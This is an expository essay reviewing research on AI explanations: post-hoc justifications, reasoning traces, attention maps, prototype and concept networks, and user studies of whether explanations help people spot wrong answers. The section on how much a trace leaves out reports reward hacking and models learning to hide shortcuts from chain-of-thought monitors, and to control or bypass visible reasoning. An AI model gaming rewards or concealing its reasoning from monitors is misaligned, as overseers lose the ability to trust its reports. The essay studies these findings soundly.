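So Sarkar's title goes too far, but his warning still holds for an ordinary chatbot reply. The reply may contain some information about the model, but the user can't tell which parts do. He also thinks such text can be useful. If an AI has written a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and that doesn't require any knowledge of the network. He suggests that when a user asks for reasons, a chatbot should say that it can't explain its own behavior and then give arguments for and against its answer.

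### Good reasons for wrong answers

All of these systems generate the reason after the answer is settled. The bird explainer takes the label as an input, Park and colleagues' second pass starts from the chosen answer, and a chatbot's input includes its earlier reply. Each can produce a good sentence supporting the answer without re-evaluating it.

In the image systems, the training examples add to the problem. The people who wrote reasons for Park and colleagues' activity photographs received the correct label and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...", so every example justified a right answer. None showed what a person would write when the label didn't fit, such as "I can't see any skis." The network learned to supply a reason, and it does so even when its answer is wrong. On the question-answering task, 29.7% of the system's justifications for a set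 of unfamiliar photographs were word-for-word copies of training sentences.

Fluency is therefore no evidence that an answer is right. The factual claims in a justification can be more useful. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the system answered that there was no need to stop and added "Because the light is green," when anyone looking at the photograph could see that the light was red. In another, it answered that a swimming bear was eating, "Because it is hungry and likes food," which gives the reader nothing to check.

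Sarkar describes how two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, and got the answer that the cases were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyers took this second output of the same model as independent evidence for the first, although a search of either database would have exposed the error.

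### Are these mere rationalizations?

Some philosophers and computer scientists consider post-hoc explanations worse than none. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Babic and colleagues, who call their apparent advantage "fool's gold" because the explanations give people a false impression that they understand the system. As Fleisher restates the objection, post-hoc explanations probably don't provide much understanding because they come from a model that computes something different from the original system and sometimes gives different outputs.

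Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that explains single decisions. For a rejected loan application, LIME creates many variants, such as one with a higher salary or a smaller debt, and records the original system's decision on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these results, giving the most weight to variants close to the real application. The largest terms in the formula show which features mattered most. Fleisher grants that LIME has both defects but denies that they prevent understanding, because good scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes, falsely, that gas molecules never interact. But the law is simple enough to use and roughly accurate in many conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. The false assumption is also informative, because it indicates that the interactions make little difference in those conditions.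 Similarly, LIME sets the influence of minor features to zero so that people can see the major ones.

This is a good defense of LIME in principle, though Fleisher acknowledges that in practice different methods often disagree about which features matter and that adversaries can fool some of them. But the defense doesn't cover the bird explainer. People trust the gas law because its predictions match measurements, and LIME fits its formula to the behavior of the system it explains, but nobody fitted the red-eyes sentence to the classifier's behavior. Fleisher's own account of what people are owed supports this objection. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, this is a genuine explanation only if her income drove the decision.

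Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, starts from how people explain their own decisions. When a town council bans tall buildings, it states that it believes the ban is necessary to protect recreational facilities, and residents can judge the decision on that basis without scans of the councillors' brains. Human brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, so Zerilli sees no reason to hold machines in the same jobs to a stricter standard. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough, provided that people can use it to predict the system's outputs for new inputs much better than chance. In one of his examples, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" doesn't mention neurons, but people can use it to predict the network's mistakes and see why its answers are unjustified.

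Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation, such as when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of. He also assumes that the systems he discusses, which learn from labeled examples, are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption doesn't carry over easily to language models, whose capacity for deception researchers now study.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, reject the comparison with people. They agree that people often justify a decision without giving, or even knowing, their actual reasons, but don't think this excuses building machines that do the same. They also object to judging explanations by which ones people prefer, the method used in the Frogger studies.

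Zerilli's requirement of prediction already excludes many justifications, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. For "because it has red eyes" to meet his standard, the classifier's answer should tend to change when someone edits the photograph to give the grebe dark eyes. Similarity to human sentences and high ratings can't show that it would. A birdwatcher who can see the eyes may not need such a test, but a loan applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether her income was the real reason.

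## Reasoning traces and written explanations tested on users

A language model can also write out its reasons before it answers, and many current models do so by default. These reasoning traces may be long and include false starts and corrections.

The order matters because each word the model writes depends on everything before it. If the trace contains the result of a long multiplication, the model can use that result in the next step. A trace therefore resembles a path explanation. It leads in steps from the question to the answer, and some of those steps may have helped produce the answer.

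A reasoning trace is text, and it can leave out steps that took place inside the network. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing the intermediate step, "Texas". A trace can also include steps that had no effect on the answer. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a trace can lead to a right answer without making sense to a reader, and that the correctness of traces and answers is only loosely correlated.

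Designers can force the answer to depend on the written reasons. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, had GPT-3.5 write a rationale from a passage and a question, and then answer the question from the rationale alone, without the passage. Leaving out the question, which both steps use, this amounts to

> P(rationale and answer | passage) = P(rationale | passage) × P(answer | rationale)

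The passage can affect the answer only through the rationale, which the reader can see. On one reading test, requiring a rationale lowered the share of exactly right answers from 70% to between 54% and 69%, depending on the format. Readers still can't see why the model chose those sentences from the passage. The study also can't show whether such rationales help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because participants rated their understanding and trust only for correct answers.

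Ordinary users usually don't see the reasoning trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appears to be a summary of it.

### How much a trace leaves out

Models in training often learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A trace that mentions the shortcut would help anyone checking the process. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while the characteristics of hacked solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts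 stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, so the pressure on the trace probably caused the drop.

The share of relevant cases in which a user scanning the trace would find a shortcut mentioned fell from almost 89% to under 64%. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, as the solutions suggest, the number of shortcuts that the traces didn't mention roughly quadrupled. These figures show that training can make a model's traces look better while its behavior gets worse, but they don't measure how often Gemini 4 itself conceals anything.

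Traces may become less informative even if developers avoid this mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make them so: solving problems without written reasoning, which makes the trace unnecessary, and controlling what the written reasoning contains, which lets a model disguise how it reached its answer. The paper found that the first ability improves as models get better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

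*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that some safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model was already doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. A model's ability to control its traces can also go unnoticed for a while. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

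Even an unfaithful trace can help someone who wants to check the answer, because they can treat it as a worked solution and redo any multiplication in it. But the trace has to be clear enough for them to spot a mistake.

### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues compared traces directly with justifications. They recruited 25 people for each of five groups, all high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but easy enough for them to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

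The first group saw only the question and the answer. The second also saw R1's full trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation by DeepSeek V3. The researchers gave V3 the question and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct. V3 had no access to R1's trace or activations, so its explanation was purely a justification. The fifth group saw a two-sided explanation, with V3's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect. Sarkar had proposed something similar as the honest response when a user asks a chatbot for its reasons.

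| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% | 58.0% |
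| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for correct judgments, such as 56.2% for the summary. Those in the table come from its appendix and fit the acceptance rates.)

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and nearly the same share of wrong ones. The difference between the two rates was as large with traces as with two-sided explanations. The paper nevertheless concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results don't support this conclusion for traces. The description fits one-sided explanations somewhat better,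 since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

False trust was highest among participants who saw only the answer, although the paper also states that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased it over the answer alone. In a footnote, the paper attributes the high false trust to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. But the other groups had no more knowledge, so the footnote implies that the explanations helped.

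Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. The paper's significance tests compare every group with the two-sided one, so they don't compare traces with the answer alone. Two of the results on judging answers are significant. Compared with people given the two-sided explanation, people given only the answer judged less accurately (p = .032), and people given the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers (p = .017). Even these results depend on the method. The paper's simpler estimate of the first effect is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (−2.6 to 17.0) that includes zero. The tests found no significant difference between traces and two-sided explanations in accuracy or in either acceptance rate.

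A rough calculation supplies the missing comparison between the trace and answer-only groups. If all judgments are treated as independent, the trace group was about 15 points better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Traces may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The two groups accepted wrong answers at almost identical rates, but a true difference of 10 points in either direction is plausible in a sample of this size. The experiment gives no good reason to think that traces are worse than showing the answer alone, or to prefer two-sided explanations to traces.

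If the model were right 70% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give between 56% and 66% correct judgments, so all five groups would do better by accepting every output. But people might accept more outputs if they knew the model was usually right.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. For problems they said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 51.2% with the one-sided one. Users most need help with problems they can't solve, and the trace did at least as well as anything else on these. For problems participants said they could solve, they did best with the answer alone (80.0%) and considerably worse with the trace (63.6%), although there were few such judgments.

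Participants' impressions of the explanations did not reliably indicate their value. After each answer, the researchers asked whether the reasoning had helped participants understand how the model reached its answer. For the one-sided explanation, 83.0% of responses were yes, although a different model had written it without any information about how R1 reached its answer. For the trace, which R1 itself produced, 56.5% were yes.

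When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. The published percentages imply that participants called the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones. A trace that users find unhelpful may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

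In the trace for one problem, an integral that R1 solved correctly, R1 states a rule for simplifying integrals of this kind, then derives it again from the beginning to check that it is always valid. Readers can look for a mistake in that derivation. The summary states only that the rule applies, so its readers have to take the rule on trust. The case against the answer in the two-sided explanation lists mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 for a quantity that equals 1, but R1 made none of them. Objections like these can be raised against any answer, so they help only if they lead the reader to check whether the mistake occurred. They didn't simply make people more suspicious, since the two-sided and answer-only groups accepted the same share of answers overall, 57.3%.

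### Finding the wrong step

If a trace works as a worked solution, its layout should affect how easily people find a mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this by prompting GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, logic and multi-step factual problems in six formats. They kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in every format, then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. Fifty people reviewed a mixture of intact and altered solutions and marked the step they thought contained an error, if any.

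In the simplest format, the model answers directly. The instruction "let's think step by step" produces the plain chain of steps, and the majority chain is one that agrees with most of five attempts. The more structured formats are a plan followed by its execution, a series of subquestions, and a general template that the model applies to the problem.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on intact solutions | Planted error located | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
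|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain chain of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority chain | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Subquestions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The plan was the most popular format, but people located 57.1% of the planted errors with it, compared with 95.5% with the plain chain. In a closing questionnaire, 16 of 50 people chose subquestions as the best format for critical evaluation, more than chose any other format, but subquestions produced the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planning and decomposition but verify better with simple steps.

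The plan and the plain chain differed greatly in how often people located errors. The claim about preference is much weaker, because the plan won by 13 votes to 11. The structured formats also can't be treated as one group, since people located 90.5% of the errors in subquestions. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% rest on very few judgments, as they would correspond to two people out of 26 and five out of 24. The paper reports no significance tests for any of these differences. The tasks also differed, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions only for subquestions and the template.

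Participants also had to say which step led most directly to the final answer. Their agreement was poor, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the solutions were in ordinary English and averaged fewer than four steps. A path explanation made of internal features would be harder for readers to follow.

All the original answers were correct, so the experiment measures whether people can find a mistake in a text, not whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Finding mistakes in the text helps people judge the answer only if mistakes in the two usually occur together. Another experiment examines a case where they don't.

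In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each judged six answers to factual questions, three with a correct rationale and three with a flawed one. They accepted 94% of the answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one, a significant difference, so they evidently noticed some of the flaws. But in the paper's example, which asks whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the model correctly answers no in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then mentions that it lies on the Atlantic. A reader who rejects the answer because of this flaw judges it less accurately than one who misses the flaw and accepts the answer.

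Sun and colleagues also added a sentence about certainty to some rationales. People accepted 96% of answers when the sentence was confident, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and 84% when it was hesitant. The researchers had attached these sentences equally to correct and flawed rationales, so the sentences contained no information about quality, yet they changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the flaws did. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference.

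### Arguments, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment included both right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had ChatGPT write a one-paragraph explanation of why the right answer was correct and, in a separate chat, another of why the wrong answer was correct. Some responses also came with links to three sources.

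| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The negative differences result from choosing questions on which intuition misleads people, so the relevant comparison is how the rates change. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and this opposite effect was significant (p = .002). Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

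Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Participants shown a wrong answer without an explanation would have asked one 65.3% of the time. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, this fell to 27.6%, almost the same as for right answers with an explanation (28.2%).

Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but didn't open any. They chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect who they were or which questions they looked up. The sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked that they were real and relevant, and generally found them accurate. Many participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would be a problem if the sources were worse.

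A source can reveal a model's error because the model didn't write the source. The model's own text can reveal one only if it includes a detail specific enough to conflict with another claim, a source or what the reader knows. Even a one-sided argument may include such a detail by accident. For example, ChatGPT's argument for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

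Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so in this small set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation and 69.7% of those with a contradictory one. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so some of the difference may come from the three questions themselves. People could have seen that the explanation refuted the answer by comparing two numbers in one paragraph, without knowing anything about Brazil or the model. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight such contradictions for readers, but want this tested with users before anyone deploys it.

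## Attention maps, module sequences and concept traces in image models

Researchers working on image models have tried to avoid the omissions in written reasoning by tying explanations to the network's own computation or by building networks whose intermediate steps people can inspect.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, took the first approach, with one network that controls a car and another that explains the controller's decisions. The controller receives the latest four frames from a dashboard camera and readings such as the car's speed, and computes an acceleration and a change of course. It divides the view into 240 cells and combines their features using attention weights, as Park and colleagues' system does to answer questions about photographs.

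The explainer then writes a sentence, for example that the car slows down because the light is red. It receives the acceleration and course that the controller chose, and it has its own attention map. To stop the two maps from diverging as they did in Park and colleagues' system, Kim and colleagues added a penalty for differences between them, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

> penalty = λ × sum over cells of c × (log c − log e)

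Here c is the controller's weight for a cell, e is the explainer's weight for the same cell, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the maps match, the penalty is zero. If there were only two cells, and the controller weighted them 0.8 and 0.2 while the explainer weighted them 0.2 and 0.8, the sum would be about 0.83. Training reduces the penalty by moving the explainer's weight toward the cells that the controller weighted most. The controller doesn't change, because the researchers trained it first and then froze it.

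The paper calls this weak alignment. With strong alignment, the explainer has no image map of its own and uses the controller's. A third version has its own map and no penalty, and the paper calls its sentences rationalizations. In one example, the controller's attention was on a vehicle ahead. The aligned versions produced the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right.

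Three judges rated the explanations for 250 video clips. An explanation counted as correct if at least two of them found no error in it. The judges found 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations correct, compared with 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations. The best and worst versions differed by only nine clips, and the paper reports no significance test. The aligned versions scored higher than the rationalizations on automatic measures of overlap with human-written explanations.

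These scores measure how closely the sentences match what people would say about the video. The human explanations came from annotators who watched recordings of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are post-hoc rationalizations. A judge can see that a light is red, but not whether the network used it. Kim and colleagues argue that internal explanations should help people anticipate what the car will do, but no participant had to predict the car's behavior or notice the controller's mistakes.

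Strong alignment may even score low because it stays close to the computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller's attention may include places where there could have been a stop sign, and that this interferes with an explainer that has to use the same map. Such places can matter to a driving decision because nothing is there, but that also makes them hard to describe in an explanation.

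### Whether attention weights explain a decision

The argument for treating an attention map as an explanation is that the weights are part of the computation. Kim and colleagues wrote that only regions with attention can affect the output.

The argument against is that a weight is not an effect. Suppose the network's last step simply multiplies the weighted sum of the cells' features by a fixed list of numbers, w. Then

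> output = sum over cells of weight × (w · features)

and the map shows only the weight. A heavily weighted cell contributes nothing if the part in brackets is zero. Two cells with equal weights look the same on the map even if one pushes the car to speed up and the other to slow down. Kim and colleagues accept that attended regions may have no causal effect. They cite an earlier method that filters out such regions, which removed about 60% of the highlighted area, but they left its use in their own system to future work.

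The claim that unattended regions cannot affect the output is also too strong. The weights add up to 1, so changing one cell's score changes the weights of all the others. A pedestrian in a lightly weighted cell could therefore alter the output by changing how much weight other cells receive.

A similar dispute concerns language models, which compute attention between words. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) call the use of attention as an explanation controversial, and they instead tested methods that trace an answer's score back to the input words. They also cite Rudin's objection that showing which parts of the input mattered doesn't show how the system used them. This objection applies to every kind of heat map. For example, a map centered on a traffic light could come from a network that stops at red lights or from one that stops at all lights.

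### Watching a network find, transform and compare

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tried to show the steps a network takes with the image regions it attends to. Their system answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, such as blocks and spheres, using small networks called modules. The Find module highlights whatever fits a word, Transform shifts the highlight from one region to a related one, and Compare produces an answer from two highlighted regions. At each step, a controller uses the question to select a module and the words it should work on.

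Take the question "how many objects are right of the blue object?"

1. The controller selects Find and the word "blue". Find produces a map of the image that highlights the blue object, and the network stores the map.
2. The controller selects Transform and the word "right". Transform takes the stored map and replaces it with one that highlights what is to the right of the blue object.
3. The controller selects the Answer module and the words "how many". Answer takes the new map and gives a score to every possible answer, and the network chooses the highest.

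If a question compares two things, the network makes and stores a map for each, and Compare then uses both.

For each step, the user sees the module's name, the most heavily weighted words and the resulting map. This path explanation is close to what the network does, but not identical. Every module runs at every step, and the network averages their results using weights from the controller. After training, one module typically gets more than 98% of the weight. When Hu and colleagues forced the network to use only that module, its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. The highlighted words are also incomplete, because the network encodes each word together with the words around it. A module that receives "blue" may also receive information about the rest of the question.

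The researchers trained one version with human-designed layouts, which specify the sequence of modules each question should need. A second version learned its own sequences from the questions and answers. They compared both with MAC, a more accurate network. MAC takes 12 steps, each with image and word maps, but uses the same general-purpose unit at every step.

| Network | Clarity of steps (1–4) | Success or failure predicted | Accuracy of the network |
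|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, human-designed layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modular, own layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

In the clarity test, online workers looked at 200 examples from each network, including its answers, and rated how well they understood the steps. In the prediction test, workers saw the steps for 100 right and 100 wrong answers, but not the answers themselves, and guessed whether the network had succeeded. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

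The network with the clearest steps was the least predictable, but the intervals overlap, and the 8-point difference between the two modular versions has a margin of error of about 10 points. It is safer to conclude that the human-designed layouts raised clarity by a full point over MAC without a detectable gain in prediction. Users predicted reliably better than chance only for the version with its own layouts.

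Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on human-designed layouts learns to imitate them, so it displays an intuitive sequence that may not be how it solves the problem. The version trained without these layouts can use any sequence that leads to the right answer. If they are right, the clearest path was partly a justification. But the paper doesn't test this, and the displayed modules do run in both versions. The path could mislead only if the modules did something other than their names suggest, for example if Find also passed on hints about the answer. Researchers could check this by altering an intermediate map and seeing whether the answer changes as the module's name implies.

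Even the 62.5% would help little in practice, because the network with its own layouts is wrong about 7% of the time, whereas half the answers in the test were wrong. If people recognized right and wrong answers equally well, out of 1,000 ordinary answers they would flag as wrong about 44 of the 70 wrong ones and 349 of the 930 right ones. The comparison between networks is also uneven, because the networks got different questions wrong, so people judged different questions for each one.

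### Prototypes and decision trees put to the test

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) more closely matched the situation of a user who has to accept or reject a prediction. It tested four kinds of explanation in 19 experiments with 50 people each, mostly using photographs of birds.

Two of the explanations came from networks that use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that the network treats as typical. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. It finds the region of a new photograph that best matches each prototype, computes a similarity score for each match, and chooses the species with the highest weighted total. Its explanation shows which parts of the bird look like parts of birds in the training photographs. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch it checks whether a prototype is present in the photograph,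 and it reaches a species after at most ten checks. Its explanation is the path through the tree, with a yes or no at each branch.

The other two explanations were heat maps. GradCAM computes one for an ordinary network after training. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence for each species from small regions of the image, so its heat map shows the evidence it used.

In the first task, people saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

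| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet heat map | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree path | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Kim and colleagues emphasize that people believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. They call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations raised acceptance or people simply tend to accept predictions.

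The last column is more informative. Without an explanation, participants would have had only a photograph and an unnamed prediction, so they could not have told correct predictions from incorrect ones. Any difference between the acceptance rates must therefore come from the explanation or from chance. The spread among participants suggests that chance is an unlikely reason for the differences with BagNet and ProtoPNet, but it could easily explain the other two. So the prototypes helped people to some extent, and the explanation most like a path helped least.

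Misunderstanding of decision trees doesn't explain this result, since people answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly. In another version of the test, people marked the first step of ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8% of predictions correctly, which is statistically no better than guessing. The problem was in the individual steps, where people's ratings of how similar a prototype was to a region of the photograph had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores. A person can follow the logic of such a path and still be unable to check whether any step in it is right.

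In the second task, people saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. When the network was right, people who saw GradCAM's heat maps picked the correct species 71.2% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the network was wrong, they picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, but they could identify the species the network had chosen 53.6% of the time. The heat maps helped people identify the network's answer but gave them almost no help in finding the true one. Photographs that the network classified correctly can't be used to distinguish these two abilities, because the network's choice is the true species. Kim and colleagues tested the prototype methods in this task only on such photographs, where people scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

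*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these tests didn't show the prototype networks as they really work, because the display hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by species, which many such networks don't do. This is a serious objection to the results for ProtoPNet, since the scores could have shown people how close the decision was. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays in response to pilot studies. ProtoTree's 511 branching points overwhelmed participants, so in the second task people saw most of the path already completed and made only the last two decisions. Showing the whole computation would have been more faithful, but there is little reason to think people would have coped better.

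People valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They also rated their own understanding between fair and good, and lowered the rating slightly once they learned how they had scored.

### Concepts that add up to the answer

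A prototype network can match a photograph to a patch for reasons people would not recognize. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that shows exactly how much each concept contributed to a decision and which pixels activated that concept.

A small network called a sparse autoencoder, inserted partway through the image model, describes the activations at each position in the image as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, which serve as the concepts, and in most versions at most 32 are active at any position. The later layers receive only this description, so no information can bypass the concepts.

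The other layers are of a kind called B-cos. For any one image, each of these layers multiplies its input by a table of numbers that depends on the image. Multiplying the tables for successive layers gives a single table for all of them together. The network's calculation can therefore be written as two sums with nothing left over:

> score for a class = sum over concepts of each concept's contribution
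>
> activation of a concept = sum over pixels of each pixel's contribution

For a photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The same method works between layers. For example, a concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels. A user could in principle trace a path from pixels to curves to wheels to the bus.

This deals with the main objection to attention maps, since a contribution includes both the weight and the value that the weight multiplies. But the sums describe one image as it is. If a concept were missing, the tables would change too, so removing it may not change the score by exactly its contribution. The researchers therefore also deleted concepts in order of contribution, and the score fell faster than when they ordered them by other measures of importance. FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard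 collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was within three percentage points of that of the same network without the concepts.

Some of the concepts this method finds are of no use to an ordinary person. In the earlier layers, deleting just a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers think they represent an average of all images. Although they matter to every decision, they can't explain why the network chose one answer over another.

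In one example, the network mistook a basketball scene for volleyball. The concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports, while one other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. This helps a developer who knows the answer is wrong understand why the network confused the two. But a user who sees only "volleyball" with a ball, jerseys and limbs would see much the same concepts if the answer were right, so even a faithful explanation of the mistake looks reasonable. If basketball scored almost as high as volleyball, the best warning would be to show the user both scores, which doesn't require any concepts.

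The concepts also need names, so the researchers tried an existing tool that matches each concept to a common English word. It named the ball concept "balls" and the jersey concept "jerseys", but the sports-shirt concept "rugby" and the limbs concept "flexible". An explanation that the model chose "volleyball" because of "flexible" would puzzle a user, even though the calculation behind it is exact.

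Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed each of 38 volunteers 46 collections of images. A collection contained the ten images that most strongly activated a concept, and volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the concept corresponded to a single idea. They rated FaCT's concepts as considerably more interpretable than the channels of an ordinary B-cos network, which are the separate sets of numbers its layers compute. Highlighting the pixels that activated a concept raised the ratings further, by about half a point for concepts from early layers. The published chart of this increase covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and scores selected for being low tend to rise when other people rate the same concepts, even without highlighting.

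The volunteers never saw a prediction, so the study can't show whether the concepts help anyone judge one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues state that faithfulness doesn't guarantee interpretability. Some of their concepts got low ratings, and they leave open whether a network could perform as well without them. Researchers studying language models have built similar paths from features and have the same problem with names.

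### What people can read from a heat map

Heat maps are still a common way to explain a network to users. Whether they can reveal an error depends partly on whether the map for a wrong label looks different from the map for a right one. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Hallucinations* that the two maps often look alike in models that match images to text, such as CLIP. For these models, a heat map shows which parts of a photograph match a given word. But if the photograph shows a dog and the word is "cat," the map may still highlight the dog.

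The paper traces this to the way the models represent words. Each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction, and related words have similar directions. The vector for "cat" can be split into a part that points in the same direction as "dog" and a part that doesn't. Many heat-map methods are at least roughly linear in the word's vector, so the map splits in the same way:

> map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for the rest of "cat"

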